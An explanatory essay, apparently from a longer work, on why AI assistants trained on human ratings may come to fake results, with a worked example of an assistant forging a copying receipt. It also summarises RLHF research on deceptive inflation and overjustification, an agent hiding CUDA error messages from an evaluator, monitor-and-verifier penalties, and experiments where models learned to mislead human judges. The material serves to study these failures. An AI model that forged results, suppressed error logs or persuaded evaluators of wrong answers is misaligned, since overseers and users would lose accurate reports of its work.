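Faking is the better option when it saves more than the loss in belief times the stake, plus the expected penalty for discovery. In Mara's case, the forged receipt saves 2. It also convinces her slightly more often than real work does, so the loss in belief times the stake is 10 × (0.9 − 0.95) = −0.5, a gain of 0.5. With no penalty, faking comes out ahead by 2.5. If the most Mara can do is withhold a fee worth 10, she has to catch more than one fake in four to make real work the better option. If she catches one in ten, the penalty must exceed 25.

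The condition doesn't include the chance that the tapes survive. The truth affects the score only by influencing what convinces Mara and what someone may later find out.

People get more honest work on the things they care about most only if real work is more convincing than a fake. Suppose the forged receipt convinces Mara just 60 per cent of the time. At a stake of 10, the assistant loses 3 in belief by faking and saves only 2, so it does better with real work. At a stake of 5 it loses only 1.5, so it does better by faking, and Mara gets fakes for her minor errands. But if fakes convince her more often than real work, as in the original figures, a higher stake makes faking more attractive. Raising the stake from 10 to 100 then increases the advantage of faking from 2.5 to 7.

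Greater skill at persuasion raises *p* and may lower *c*, which favours faking. At a stake of 10, forging the receipt is the assistant's better option if it convinces Mara more than 70 per cent of the time. Greater skill at the real job lowers *C* and raises *P*, which favours honest work, but the improvement may have to be very large. If the receipt convinces her 95 per cent of the time, the cost of copying would have to fall from 3 to below 0.5, less than the cost of the forgery, for honest work to be the better option. If the assistant also learned to copy tapes without failing, a cost below 1.5 would be enough.

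An assistant may also become more efficient at everything. Suppose the receipt convinces Mara three times in four. Faking saves 2 in effort and loses 1.5 through lower credibility, so the assistant does better by faking. If both faking and real work took half the effort, faking would save only 1, and the assistant would do better with real work. General efficiency favours honesty here because it reduces the saving without changing the difference in credibility. If fakes are at least as credible as real work and take less effort, no such improvement will make real work the better option.

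*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a model where people try to score above a classifier's cut-off. They can improve, which takes more effort but is certain to work, or manipulate their data, which takes less effort but is risky. If improvement takes little effort, people further below the cut-off improve and those just below it manipulate. If it takes a great deal, everyone who acts manipulates. Moving the cut-off changes who chooses which action, but the overall pattern depends only on how much effort the two actions take and how well they work. Raising the cut-off alone therefore won't make a system that encourages only manipulation encourage improvement.

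### Ratings

If the score comes from a rating form, *P* and *p* become the chances of a good rating instead of the chances that Mara believes the tapes are safe. An assistant can then raise the score without affecting the tapes or her beliefs about them.

Flattery is one way to raise the rating, whatever Mara thinks of the work. Suppose spending 0.5 on charm adds 1 point. Every assistant then has a reason to be charming, and if they all have enough to spend on it, charm doesn't change which of the three ways of working wins. But an assistant with only 3 to spend can't do open work and also be charming, while a forger with the same amount can forge, be charming and have 1.5 left over, for a score of 9.

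The scores also depend on when Mara fills in the form. Suppose she has a 40 per cent chance of discovering a forged receipt within a year, perhaps because she asks the archive for a tape. If she fills in the form on the day the receipt arrives, fakery scores 8.5 and open work 6. If she fills it in a year later, the fake still convinces her only 57 per cent of the time, so fakery scores 4.7, less than open work. The difference comes entirely from the date of the form, since the lie and her chance of discovering it are the same in both cases.

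A rating can also be better evidence than these examples suggest. People sometimes give low marks because of a vague suspicion they wouldn't call a belief, and an assistant who knows this has some reason not to arouse it. This helps only if Mara tends to get suspicious because the work is bad, rather than merely because the assistant's manner is awkward.

### An evaluator who knows how the assistant works

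Fakery did well in these examples because Mara believed the receipt. Suppose instead that she knows exactly how this assistant works and revises her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Suppose also that the score depends on her *credence*, the probability she gives to the tapes' survival. A forged receipt from an assistant she knows to be a forger leaves her credence at 0. An assistant that works silently tells her nothing, but she knows it saves nine sets in ten, so her credence is 0.9. Open work still gives an average credence of 0.9. The scores based on belief are now 6 for open work, 7 for silent work and −1 for fakery, the same as the scores based on the fact.

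Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove this as a general result in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a mathematical study of AI systems trained on human feedback. The proof relies on the fact that the overall probability that the tapes survive equals the average of their probability of surviving given each possible piece of evidence, weighted by how often that evidence turns up. An evaluator who reasons perfectly and knows the agent's policy, meaning its rule for acting in every situation, assigns the right probability of survival given each piece of evidence. She may be wrong about a particular set of tapes, but her errors cancel out across many jobs. Lang and colleagues point out that she could even work out how well the policy does on average without seeing any evidence. They reasonably call these assumptions unrealistic.

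Even perfect updating leaves some room for manipulation. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can't lie about the results of an investigation or hide them, but can choose what to investigate. If the investigation were perfectly informative, the judge would convict 30 per cent of defendants. Instead, the prosecutor designs one that incriminates all the guilty and three-sevenths of the innocent, which in 100 cases means 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. Anyone it incriminates is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all 60.

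The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and gets the probabilities right. Her credence in guilt is 50 per cent in 60 cases and zero in the other 40, which averages to the correct 30 per cent. The prosecutor still gains, because the judge has to turn her credence into a verdict of guilty or not guilty. Evidence that lowers her credence in some cases doesn't hurt the prosecutor, since the judge would have acquitted those defendants anyway.

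Mara faces the same problem if she clicks thumbs-up whenever she thinks it at least as likely as not that her tapes are safe. Suppose an assistant succeeds in only 30 per cent of jobs. It could choose an honest test, such as playing only the first minute of each tape, that all the good copies and three-sevenths of the bad ones pass. A pass would leave Mara 50 per cent confident, so the assistant would get a thumbs-up in 60 per cent of jobs. If she reported her credence as a percentage instead, the average would be 30 whatever test the assistant chose, and the assistant could raise it only by saving more tapes. So with a fully informed evaluator, a graded score removes the incentive to choose a less informative test, which a yes-or-no score creates.

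In practice, Mara is likely to know how assistants generally behave, but not what this one has done. Suppose that half of all assistants do real work and send a genuine receipt when it succeeds, while the other half send forgeries that look the same. In 100 jobs, she gets 45 genuine receipts and 50 forged ones. If she knows these figures, a receipt gives her a credence of about 47 per cent that the tape survived. Her average credence over all 100 jobs is 45 per cent, which matches the share of tapes that survive, so she is not fooled on average. But a forger scores about 3.7 and a real worker about 1.3, because the forger always sends a receipt and forging takes less effort.

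If Mara then keeps the higher scorers, a growing share of her assistants will be forgers, and she will trust receipts less and less until she rightly believes nobody. Her beliefs may be accurate on average at every stage, yet she ends up with no tapes. The result proved by Lang and colleagues doesn't help her, because it requires her credence to change whenever this particular assistant changes its policy, and here it changes only when the whole mixture of assistants does.

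### Effort spent on appearances

Economists call a related problem *signal jamming*. People try to distort the evidence others use to judge them. The others expect this and correct for it, so nobody is fooled, but anyone who stopped would be judged too harshly because others would still make the correction.

Suppose polishing a report makes the work look 2 points better and takes effort that the assistant values at 1 point. Mara knows that every assistant does this, so she takes 2 points off each report. An assistant who stopped polishing would save the effort, but she would still take off the 2 points, leaving the assistant 1 point worse off. All the assistants would do better if they stopped polishing and she stopped correcting, but each would then gain by starting again.

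The economist Bengt Holmström gave a well-known version in his work on managers' careers. Neither the manager nor the employers know how able the manager is, so employers judge by results, and the manager works harder to look more able. The employer at least gets some real work out of this. Heinsalu (2018) corrects some mathematical errors in the model in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* and finds that its results stay qualitatively the same.

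Stein (1989), *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, describes a less benign version. Managers care about today's share price, and investors reasonably treat high earnings today as a sign of high earnings later. Managers therefore inflate this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, by selling assets too early or skipping worthwhile investments that outsiders can't see, such as giving clients more attention. Investors expect this and allow for it, so the share price is right, but the firm has still given up good investments. A manager who stopped inflating earnings would look worse than the others, because investors would still make the same allowance.

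Stein works out how far managers will go. Let *b* be the amount by which they inflate this year's earnings, and *c*′(*b*) what the last extra dollar costs the firm next year. Let *r* be the discount rate, *π* the share of their stock that they will sell at today's price, and *α* the weight that investors give to current earnings when forecasting future ones. In equilibrium,

*c*′(*b*) = (1 + *r*)/(1 − *π*) × (1 + *πα*/*r*).

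If managers don't intend to sell any stock, *π* is 0 and the right-hand side is 1 + *r*. They then give up next year's money only at a fair rate, and they don't inflate earnings. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, a fair rate is $1.10 next year for $1 now. If managers will sell just 5 per cent of their stock and investors give current earnings a weight of one half, they will give up about $1.45 next year to show the last extra dollar today.

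The incentive to inflate grows with *α*, so people have more reason to manipulate evidence when others take it more seriously. Stein suggests that start-ups face less of this pressure because their current earnings are a poor guide to their future. He also expects firms to protect investments that outsiders can easily see, such as a new factory, and sacrifice less visible ones. Mara should similarly expect the archive to label its boxes well, and worry about the temperature at which it stores them.

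Even so, an assistant who pays attention to appearances isn't necessarily wasting effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, stress that some ways of improving a score are gaming and others are real improvement. In their model, an evaluator sees only certain features of a person's performance and chooses a rule for turning them into a score, and the person then decides how to divide their effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if some reasonable rule can induce the kind of effort the evaluator wants, a linear rule, which weights the features and adds them up, can too.

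This means Mara should give weight to whatever careful copying improves more than forgery does, such as the sound of a tape she picks at random, and little to the tone of the covering letter. It also means that if no set of weights works, a cleverer formula won't either. She will have to observe something new or change how hard it is to copy carefully or to forge.

### What is good and what gets scored

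Rejecting SDS does not by itself remove the incentive to deceive, because an assistant responds to the score it receives rather than to what is good for Mara. On the simplest desire theory, the forged receipt is worth −1 and silent work 7. But if the score comes from asking Mara what she believes, the forger gets 8.5 and the silent worker 0, whatever theory of welfare the form's designer accepts.

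Lang and colleagues show that a score that depends on the evaluator's beliefs equals the score based on the facts, plus the average amount by which she overestimates the result, minus the average amount by which she underestimates it. For silent work, Mara's overestimates come to 0.2 and her underestimates to 7.2, so the score falls from 7 to 0. For fakery, the overestimate is 9.5, which raises the score from −1 to 8.5. An agent can therefore raise such a score by doing better work, creating overestimates or removing underestimates. Open work removes underestimates honestly. Its score based on the facts is 1 lower than that of silent work, but its score based on Mara's beliefs is 6 higher because she can now see what the assistant has done.

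The choice of theory still matters because it determines which of these changes are improvements. Two hypothetical charities pay to preserve family recordings. One's trustees accept the simplest desire theory, and the other's accept SDS. Both charities send their clients the same form and rehire the assistants with the best scores, so both end up employing forgers.

Now someone offers each charity an inspection that would replace the forgers with silent workers. By the first charity's standard, the inspection would raise the value of each job from −1 to 7, so its trustees should be willing to pay up to 8 per job for it. By the second charity's standard, it would reduce the value of each job from 8.5 to 0, so its trustees should refuse it even if it were free.

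## Training on feedback from people who see only part of the outcome

Mara can influence how her assistants work only by choosing which of them to rehire, but the developers of an AI system can repeatedly adjust the system itself to raise its score. Many developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which the score comes from people's judgements of the system's work. Developers have trained chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude this way. Lang and colleagues ask what such training produces when the people judging the system see only part of what it has done.

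### From comparisons to a trained policy

In a simple form of RLHF, developers go through three steps:

1. They show an evaluator two attempts at a task, and she picks the one she prefers. They collect many such choices.
2. They fit a *reward model*, a program that gives each attempt a number, so that the numbers predict her choices as accurately as possible.
3. They train the system's policy to produce attempts that get high numbers from the reward model. The evaluator doesn't have to look at these attempts herself.

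Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how people choose. Let *G* be the *return* of an attempt, meaning the total value to the evaluator of everything that happens in it. The usual assumption is that she picks attempt A over attempt B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(*G*(A) − *G*(B)))),

where β is larger the more consistently she picks the better one. If β is 1, she picks A half the time when the two are equally good, 73 per cent of the time when A is better by 1, and 95 per cent of the time when A is better by 3.

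Developers can also use the formula backwards. If the evaluator picks A over B 73 per cent of the time, A's return must be higher by 1. With unlimited comparisons, developers can work out the return of every possible attempt, except for an unknown constant added to all of them. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best. So if the evaluator sees everything that matters to her, her choices are enough to identify the best policy.

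### What the evaluator sees

In the model Lang and colleagues study, the evaluator sees only an *observation* of each attempt, such as a log file. She uses the log to form a belief, which assigns a probability to each sequence of events that might have produced it. She then chooses between logs based on the return she expects each attempt to have earned, given her belief about it.

The training procedure treats her choices as if she had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore recovers the return she *expects* from what she sees, which Lang and colleagues call *G_obs*, instead of the true return *G*. Training then favours the policy with the highest average *G_obs*, written *J_obs*. The average true return is written *J*. The result also holds for *direct preference optimization*, a popular variant that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

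If the evaluator wants a certain outcome, *J* measures how fully she gets it, and *J_obs* measures how fully she believes she gets it. Someone who accepts subjective desire satisfactionism could regard *J_obs* as roughly the right target. For anyone who rejects that view, it matters how much a policy can raise *J_obs* without raising *J*.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

As with the scores based on Mara's beliefs, a policy's *J_obs* is its *J* plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Lang and colleagues use these two errors to define two faults that a policy can have in comparison with some reference policy:

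- **Deceptive inflation:** the evaluator overestimates its results more, and it has a higher *J_obs*.
- **Overjustification:** the evaluator underestimates its results less, but it has a lower *J*.

Overjustification means giving up something of value to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who has an hour a week with her supervisor. She could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. If she spends the whole hour on last week's work, the supervisor gets a more accurate view of what she has done, but they plan nothing.

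The paper's main theorem assumes that the same course of events always produces the same observation. If one policy is truly best but doesn't look best, and another looks best but isn't truly best, then the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the first.

The proof is short. Suppose the truly best policy is worth 10 and looks worth 8, while the best-looking one is worth 7 and looks worth 9. The difference between looks and worth is −2 for the truly best policy and +2 for the best-looking one. This difference is just overestimation minus underestimation, so the best-looking policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both. If it has more overestimation, this is deceptive inflation, because it also looks better. If it has less underestimation, this is overjustification, because it is also worth less. (The appendix prints the comparison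 of true values the wrong way round, but the proof needs it as given here.)

Li, Liu and colleagues restate the result as an inequality in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026). If an inferior policy looks best, the evaluator's error must have shifted in its favour by at least as much as the true return fell. In the example, the error shifts by 4 and the true return falls by 3.

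The theorem needs the assumption about observations only to guarantee that *J_obs* is the training objective. If the same events could produce different logs, the evaluator's choice frequencies would no longer translate exactly into average returns. The rest of the proof is mostly routine. It classifies what has gone wrong when the best-looking policy isn't the best one, but it doesn't show how often that happens or how much worse that policy is.

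It also doesn't imply that the evaluator ends up overrating the policy. For example, a policy might choose among four options worth 10, −30, 6 and 2. The first two look the same to her, and so do the last two. If she thinks the two options in each pair are equally likely, each option in the first pair looks worth −10 and each in the second looks worth 4. Training on her feedback will never lead the policy to choose the option worth 10, because she can't tell it from the one worth −30. At best, she gets the option worth 6, which is better than it looks to her but worth 4 less than the best option. Lang and colleagues describe several cases of this kind, including one where the evaluator overrates the chosen policy but it is still the best available.

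A policy may even sacrifice value to hide something it didn't cause. In another of their examples, a task sometimes starts badly by chance. The agent could still earn some reward, but only by doing something that reveals the bad start. Training can teach it to give up that reward so that the evaluator will think the task started well. When the task does start well, the agent can learn to give up some reward for a chance to show her that it did.

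### Hiding an error message

In their main example, an AI agent has to install software on a computer. It first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which always works. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the card for general computing. If it tries, it can leave error messages on, or discard them by adding a few characters to the command. The evaluator reads only the log, which shows successes either way.

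Installing the drivers is worth 1, and a successful CUDA installation is worth another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further *k* because the evaluator dislikes it when agents hide failures. When the log shows only the drivers, the agent either stopped after installing them or hid a failed CUDA installation. Let *h* be the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when she sees such a log. The table shows her estimates when *k* is 1 and *h* is one half.

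| What happens | What the log shows | True return | Return she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops after the drivers | Drivers installed | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides it | Drivers installed | −5 | −2 |
| CUDA fails openly | Drivers installed, then an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA works | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. Installing it openly is worth (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 on average and looks worth the same to the evaluator. Installing it with the errors hidden is worth (11 − 5)/2 = 3 but looks worth (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5. Stopping is worth 1 and looks worth −2. Open installation is the best policy, but training selects hiding the errors because it looks best. Hiding them is an example of deceptive inflation.

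To find out when hiding pays, we need only compare how a hidden failure looks with how an open one looks. A log that mentions only the drivers looks worth 1 − *h*(5 + *k*), and an open failure looks worth −4. Hiding wins if

1 − *h*(5 + *k*) > −4, that is, if *h* < 5/(5 + *k*).

With *k* = 1, hiding is the better choice unless the evaluator is more than 83 per cent sure that such a log conceals a failure. With *k* = 5, the threshold is 50 per cent. Even if she hates hidden failures enough to make *k* 45, hiding is still better if her suspicion is below 10 per cent. The formula doesn't include the chance that the installation works, because hiding makes no difference when it works.

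An evaluator who knew that the agent had learned to hide errors would raise *h* to 1, but her belief is fixed in the model, so the agent keeps fooling her.

More suspicion doesn't always help. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so that the agent should stop after the drivers. If *h* is 0.9 and *k* is 1, stopping looks worth 1 − 5.4 = −4.4, because the evaluator takes it for a hidden failure. Installing openly is worth −2.5 and looks worth −2.5, so it looks better than both stopping and hiding, which looks worth about −2.9. Training therefore selects an installation that will probably fail, just to show that the agent isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, and it leaves the evaluator 3.5 worse off than if the agent had stopped.

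If she were less suspicious, training would select hiding, which is worth −3.4. No level of suspicion would make training select stopping, because hiding errors produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success. Hiding therefore looks better than stopping as long as there is some chance of success.

### Logging too much

In a second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installer reports only errors, so the log looks the same whether the installation succeeds or the agent never tries it. The agent can also turn on a detailed log, which proves that the installation worked, but the evaluator would prefer not to read it.

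Values here are measured relative to having Python alone. A success with a quiet log is worth 5, a success with a detailed log is worth 4, and a failure is worth −1. The installation works half the time. When the log mentions only Python, the evaluator trusts to some degree that NumPy is installed too.

| | True value | How it looks if her trust is 90% | How it looks if her trust is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
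| **Stop after Python** | 0 | **4.5** | 0.5 |
| **Install NumPy quietly** | **2** | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| **Install NumPy with a detailed log** | 1.5 | 1.5 | **1.5** |

Training selects stopping if her trust is above 30 per cent and the detailed log if it is below. It never selects the quiet installation, which is the best option, because a successful quiet installation looks the same to her as stopping, and a failed one looks worse.

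When her trust is high, an agent that stops is deceptive by the definition above, even though it has concealed nothing and the log accurately shows that it installed Python. Many people would blame her misplaced trust instead. Calling the agent deceptive still makes sense if we care about what training rewards, since the agent scores well only because she is wrong.

Lang and colleagues tested both thresholds by training on the choices of a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they had set. In the CUDA example, the agent's behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, it matched the prediction in all but four of the settings they tried. In those four, training selected the detailed log, although the theory predicted stopping. These tests confirm the algebra, but they don't measure how suspicious real people are of a short log.

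### Can the evaluator compensate?

Lang and colleagues show that sometimes no change in a person's answers would make training on them lead to the right policy. Their counterexample is abstract, but it fits Mara's tapes well. Suppose an assistant can return the tapes uncopied, send a forged receipt, or try to copy them. If the copying works, Mara gets a genuine receipt that looks exactly like the forgery. Occasionally it fails, and the assistant returns the tapes.

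Mara can only express a preference between receipts and returned tapes, so training cannot single out the policy she wants, which is to do the real work. If she prefers receipts, training selects forgery, because forgery produces a receipt every time. If she prefers returned tapes, training selects an assistant that never tries. If she is indifferent, training does not favour the real work over forgery or not trying.

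### Interpreting feedback in the light of beliefs

Developers could instead change how they interpret her answers. If they know what she believes when she sees each log, they can look for returns that would lead someone with those beliefs to make the choices she made. Lang and colleagues tried this in four cases from the installation examples, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they supplied to the training procedure.

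| Case | Ordinary training selects | Belief-aware training selects | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, works 50% of the time, suspicion 50% | Hiding errors | Hiding errors | Installing openly |
| CUDA, works 10% of the time, suspicion 90% | Installing openly | Stopping | Stopping |
| NumPy, trust 90% | Stopping | Quiet installation | Quiet installation |
| NumPy, trust 10% | Detailed log | Quiet installation | Quiet installation |

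Belief-aware training found the best policy in three of the four cases, and ordinary training found it in none. But Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the CUDA example to luck, and their theory guarantees only the two NumPy results.

The theory gives no guarantee in the CUDA example because the evaluator's choices leave some *ambiguity* about what she values. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off the error messages. Suppose that when she sees this log, she thinks the two cases are equally likely, and that she values a success at 10 in either case. Her choices show only that a success is worth 10 *on average*. She would make the same choices if she valued a success at 0 with the messages on and 20 with them off. A training procedure that settled on those values would teach the agent to switch the messages off, and no number of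 further comparisons would correct it.

In the NumPy example, her choices are enough to answer the question. The only ambiguous log is the one that mentions only Python. The return of an attempt is the sum of the values of the states the computer passes through, and the developers can learn enough of these values from other logs to work out the value of stopping after Python. They also know how likely she thinks each explanation of the ambiguous log is, so they can then work out the value of a quiet success.

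Belief-aware training can do worse than ordinary training when ambiguity remains. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some of the returns compatible with the evaluator's choices lead to a policy even worse than the one that looks best to her. They also prove that, if no ambiguity remains, a sufficiently small error in the developers' account of her beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. This is useful because nobody will ever know an evaluator's beliefs exactly, but the proof covers only small errors, and an account of what real people infer from a log could easily be far off.

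### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that evaluators think in *features*, such as whether a piece of code is simple or has a security hole, since real people don't assign probabilities to every sequence of events that might have taken place on a computer. The evaluator believes that each feature is present to some degree. Her score is the sum of these degrees, each multiplied by how much she likes or dislikes the feature. The model also covers people who can see everything but can't judge it, such as someone who reads every line of a proof and can't tell whether it is correct.

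Suppose an evaluator scores four blocks of code. She believes that none of them has a security hole, but one does. Her scores therefore contain no information about how she feels about security holes. Even with an exact model of her beliefs, a training procedure could infer that she likes them and train a system to write code with more of them.

If she also scores a block identical to the one whose hole she missed, but notices the hole this time, the two scores differ only because she thinks one block has a hole and the other doesn't. The difference therefore shows how much she dislikes holes. A procedure that accounts for the missed hole can work out her values despite her mistake. A procedure that treated both holes as noticed would have two blocks with the same features but different scores, and couldn't explain the difference.

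General knowledge about what people value can also remove ambiguity. In another example, an evaluator watches a robot hand press a button on a small grid, but sees it only from below, so she can't always tell how high up the hand is. Her feedback would fit a reward for a press in one position and a penalty for a press in the mirror-image position. If the developers assume she doesn't care which way up the scene is, only the correct returns fit her feedback.

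All of this still requires a list of her features, which nobody has. Lang and Forré show that developers can do without this list if they use a model rich enough to represent every combination of values and feedback that her actual beliefs allow. But the model must also leave no ambiguity, and a richer model leaves at least as much as her true one, and often more. They suggest building such models from large AI systems, whose internal representations may translate into human concepts, but they leave testing this preliminary proposal to others.

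### Messages, later consequences and penalties

In the model of Lang and colleagues, what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the computer. They deliberately leave out agents that *tell* the evaluator what happened, such as one that manages her savings and assures her that they are growing. Mara's assistant is such an agent. The theorem would apply to its messages if we counted them, once sent, as part of the state. But the model doesn't describe how people decide whether to believe an agent's reports, which is probably what matters most in Mara's case.

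*RLHS* (2025) criticises the model for including the user's interests only during the interaction, not afterwards. For example, Mara might later throw away the original tapes because she believes the copies are safe. The return *G* could in principle include such losses, but the installation examples end with the log, so they leave out much of the harm a false belief can cause.

Li and colleagues object to modelling beliefs in open-ended tasks, because beliefs specified by hand for one task don't transfer to free conversation. They instead add a *monitor* and a *verifier* to the training. The monitor examines the complete record of what the agent did and tries to expose deception, and the verifier checks the monitor's accusations. The agent receives a penalty for each accusation the verifier upholds.

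They prove that, with a perfect verifier, the agent will not deceive if its expected penalty for any deceptive policy exceeds what it gains from the evaluator's error. In the first CUDA example, hiding errors makes the policy look 1.5 better than it is, and the agent has a failure to hide in half its attempts, so a penalty above 3 for each hidden failure satisfies their condition. A penalty above 2 would be enough here, because hiding looks only 1 better than installing openly.

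The guarantee still holds if the verifier makes some mistakes, as long as they are too small to make a false accusation more rewarding than a true one and the penalties remain large enough. It also requires the monitor to have a complete record of what the agent did. To apply it to Mara's tapes, someone would have to follow the assistant to the archive and record everything the assistant did there.

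## Experiments in which ratings and results come apart

Mara can't follow her assistant to the archive, but researchers can choose tasks whose true results they know and compare those results with what evaluators believe or report. The two can differ even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses either to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors or to active classes that alternated between group work and instructor feedback. Both groups covered the same content with the same handouts, and the instructors didn't try to persuade students that either method was better. Students in the active classes learned more than those in the lectures, but felt that they had learned less.

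In interviews afterwards, some students complained that the active classes felt disjointed and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning* quotes Deslauriers's explanation that a superstar lecturer makes students feel they are learning, but an hour later they won't remember what they heard. A 2019 Harvard Gazette article includes the suggestion that this could be why students' evaluations of their teachers seem unrelated to how much they learn. If so, students could learn less at a university that promoted its best-rated teachers, even if none of those teachers had told them anything false.

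### Three explanations for a gap

When training raises an AI system's ratings but not its results, the system may be misleading evaluators because doing so raises its ratings. It may also have become more convincing in general without getting better at the task, or it may simply be wrong. These causes need different remedies, because better information helps a system that makes honest mistakes but does little for one that already has the correct information and scores higher by withholding it.

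| Explanation | What the system has to go on | What we should expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| **Rewarded deception:** false reports score better, so training makes them more common. | It has the information it needs for a true report. | False reports increase where the truth would lose points, and don't increase if training rewards the true result. |
| **Persuasion without accuracy:** its answers become more convincing, whether or not they are right. | It may have no idea which of its answers are right. | Evaluators approve more of its wrong answers, and more of its right ones too. |
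| **Plain error:** it gets the facts wrong. | It lacks the information or misreads it. | False reports are about as common without training on ratings, and better information makes them rarer. |

One useful control is to give the system the truth and see whether its reports match. Another is to train a second copy on the true results instead of the ratings. If false reports become common only in the copy trained on ratings, the ratings are responsible. This result is consistent with both rewarded deception and persuasion without accuracy, so to distinguish them, researchers also have to examine which answers become misleading and what the system could have known.

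A system can earn good ratings for a task it hasn't done without planning to deceive anyone. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's choices between short video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The people couldn't tell the difference, so training did not favour a real grasp over an apparent one. Adding a second camera angle would have been a good control. If the hand had then learned to grasp the ball, we could blame the narrow view, but if it hadn't, grasping may have been too hard for it.

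### Convincing answers from a system that couldn't know

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for a similar effect in language models, using real evaluators. In one task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program. They judged output from before and after RLHF for 250 questions in each task, without knowing which version had produced it. They earned more for correct judgements.

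For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one that imitated people's general preferences between chatbots' answers and one that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded programs for passing the benchmark's two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. As independent measures, they used an answer key from readers without a time limit and, for the programs, the benchmark's full set of tests, about 34 per problem.

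| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong output they approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the second, evaluators ended up misjudging 58.5 per cent of answers, which is worse than chance, though being unsure about a correct answer counted as an error. They don't seem to have become careless. On programs, they spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's output, compared with 540 on the original's, and wrote slightly more tests.

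As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a true reward, for giving correct answers or passing all the tests, and had people judge the output for 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the share of wrong output that people approved rose much less than it had under the flawed rewards. On the reading task, evaluators often said they were unsure, because the model had not been rewarded for arguing well. So the increase in convincing mistakes came from the flawed rewards rather than plain error.

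To choose between the other two explanations, we need to know whether the model could have found the right answer. In the reading task, it usually couldn't. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the training code cut each passage to about 480 tokens (the word fragments that models read), from an average of about 5,000. They estimate that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they repeated the training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

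They then reran the reading experiment that used general preferences, with a newer model, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as the reward rose. When they kept the newer model but cut the passage as before, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, and something about the older model or its prompts explains why accuracy originally fell. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, so we don't know whether people would still have found the corrected model's mistakes more convincing.

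*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's side that popular training software often shortens texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model represents real evaluators, who don't have time to check long articles. The second point is reasonable, since people who check AI systems' work often see only part of what matters, but it doesn't explain why the system itself should be unable to read the passage. The reading results are best described as persuasion without accuracy. They show that a model can learn to argue well for answers it can't check, which is worrying, but not that it conceals what it knows.

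The programming results are more reliable. The training procedure cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read, but the critics say they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect. The reward was also close to what evaluators checked. One incorrect program passed all four of an evaluator's tests and completely convinced the evaluator, but passed only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. Training on the easiest tests produced programs that passed easy tests, including some the model had never seen.

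It is less clear whether the model contained any information that such programs were wrong. Wen and colleagues tried to detect them with a method that reads a model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when given a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. We would expect this result if nothing inside the model distinguished its wrong programs from its right ones, but also if the method isn't very good.

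### Telling users that a booking succeeded

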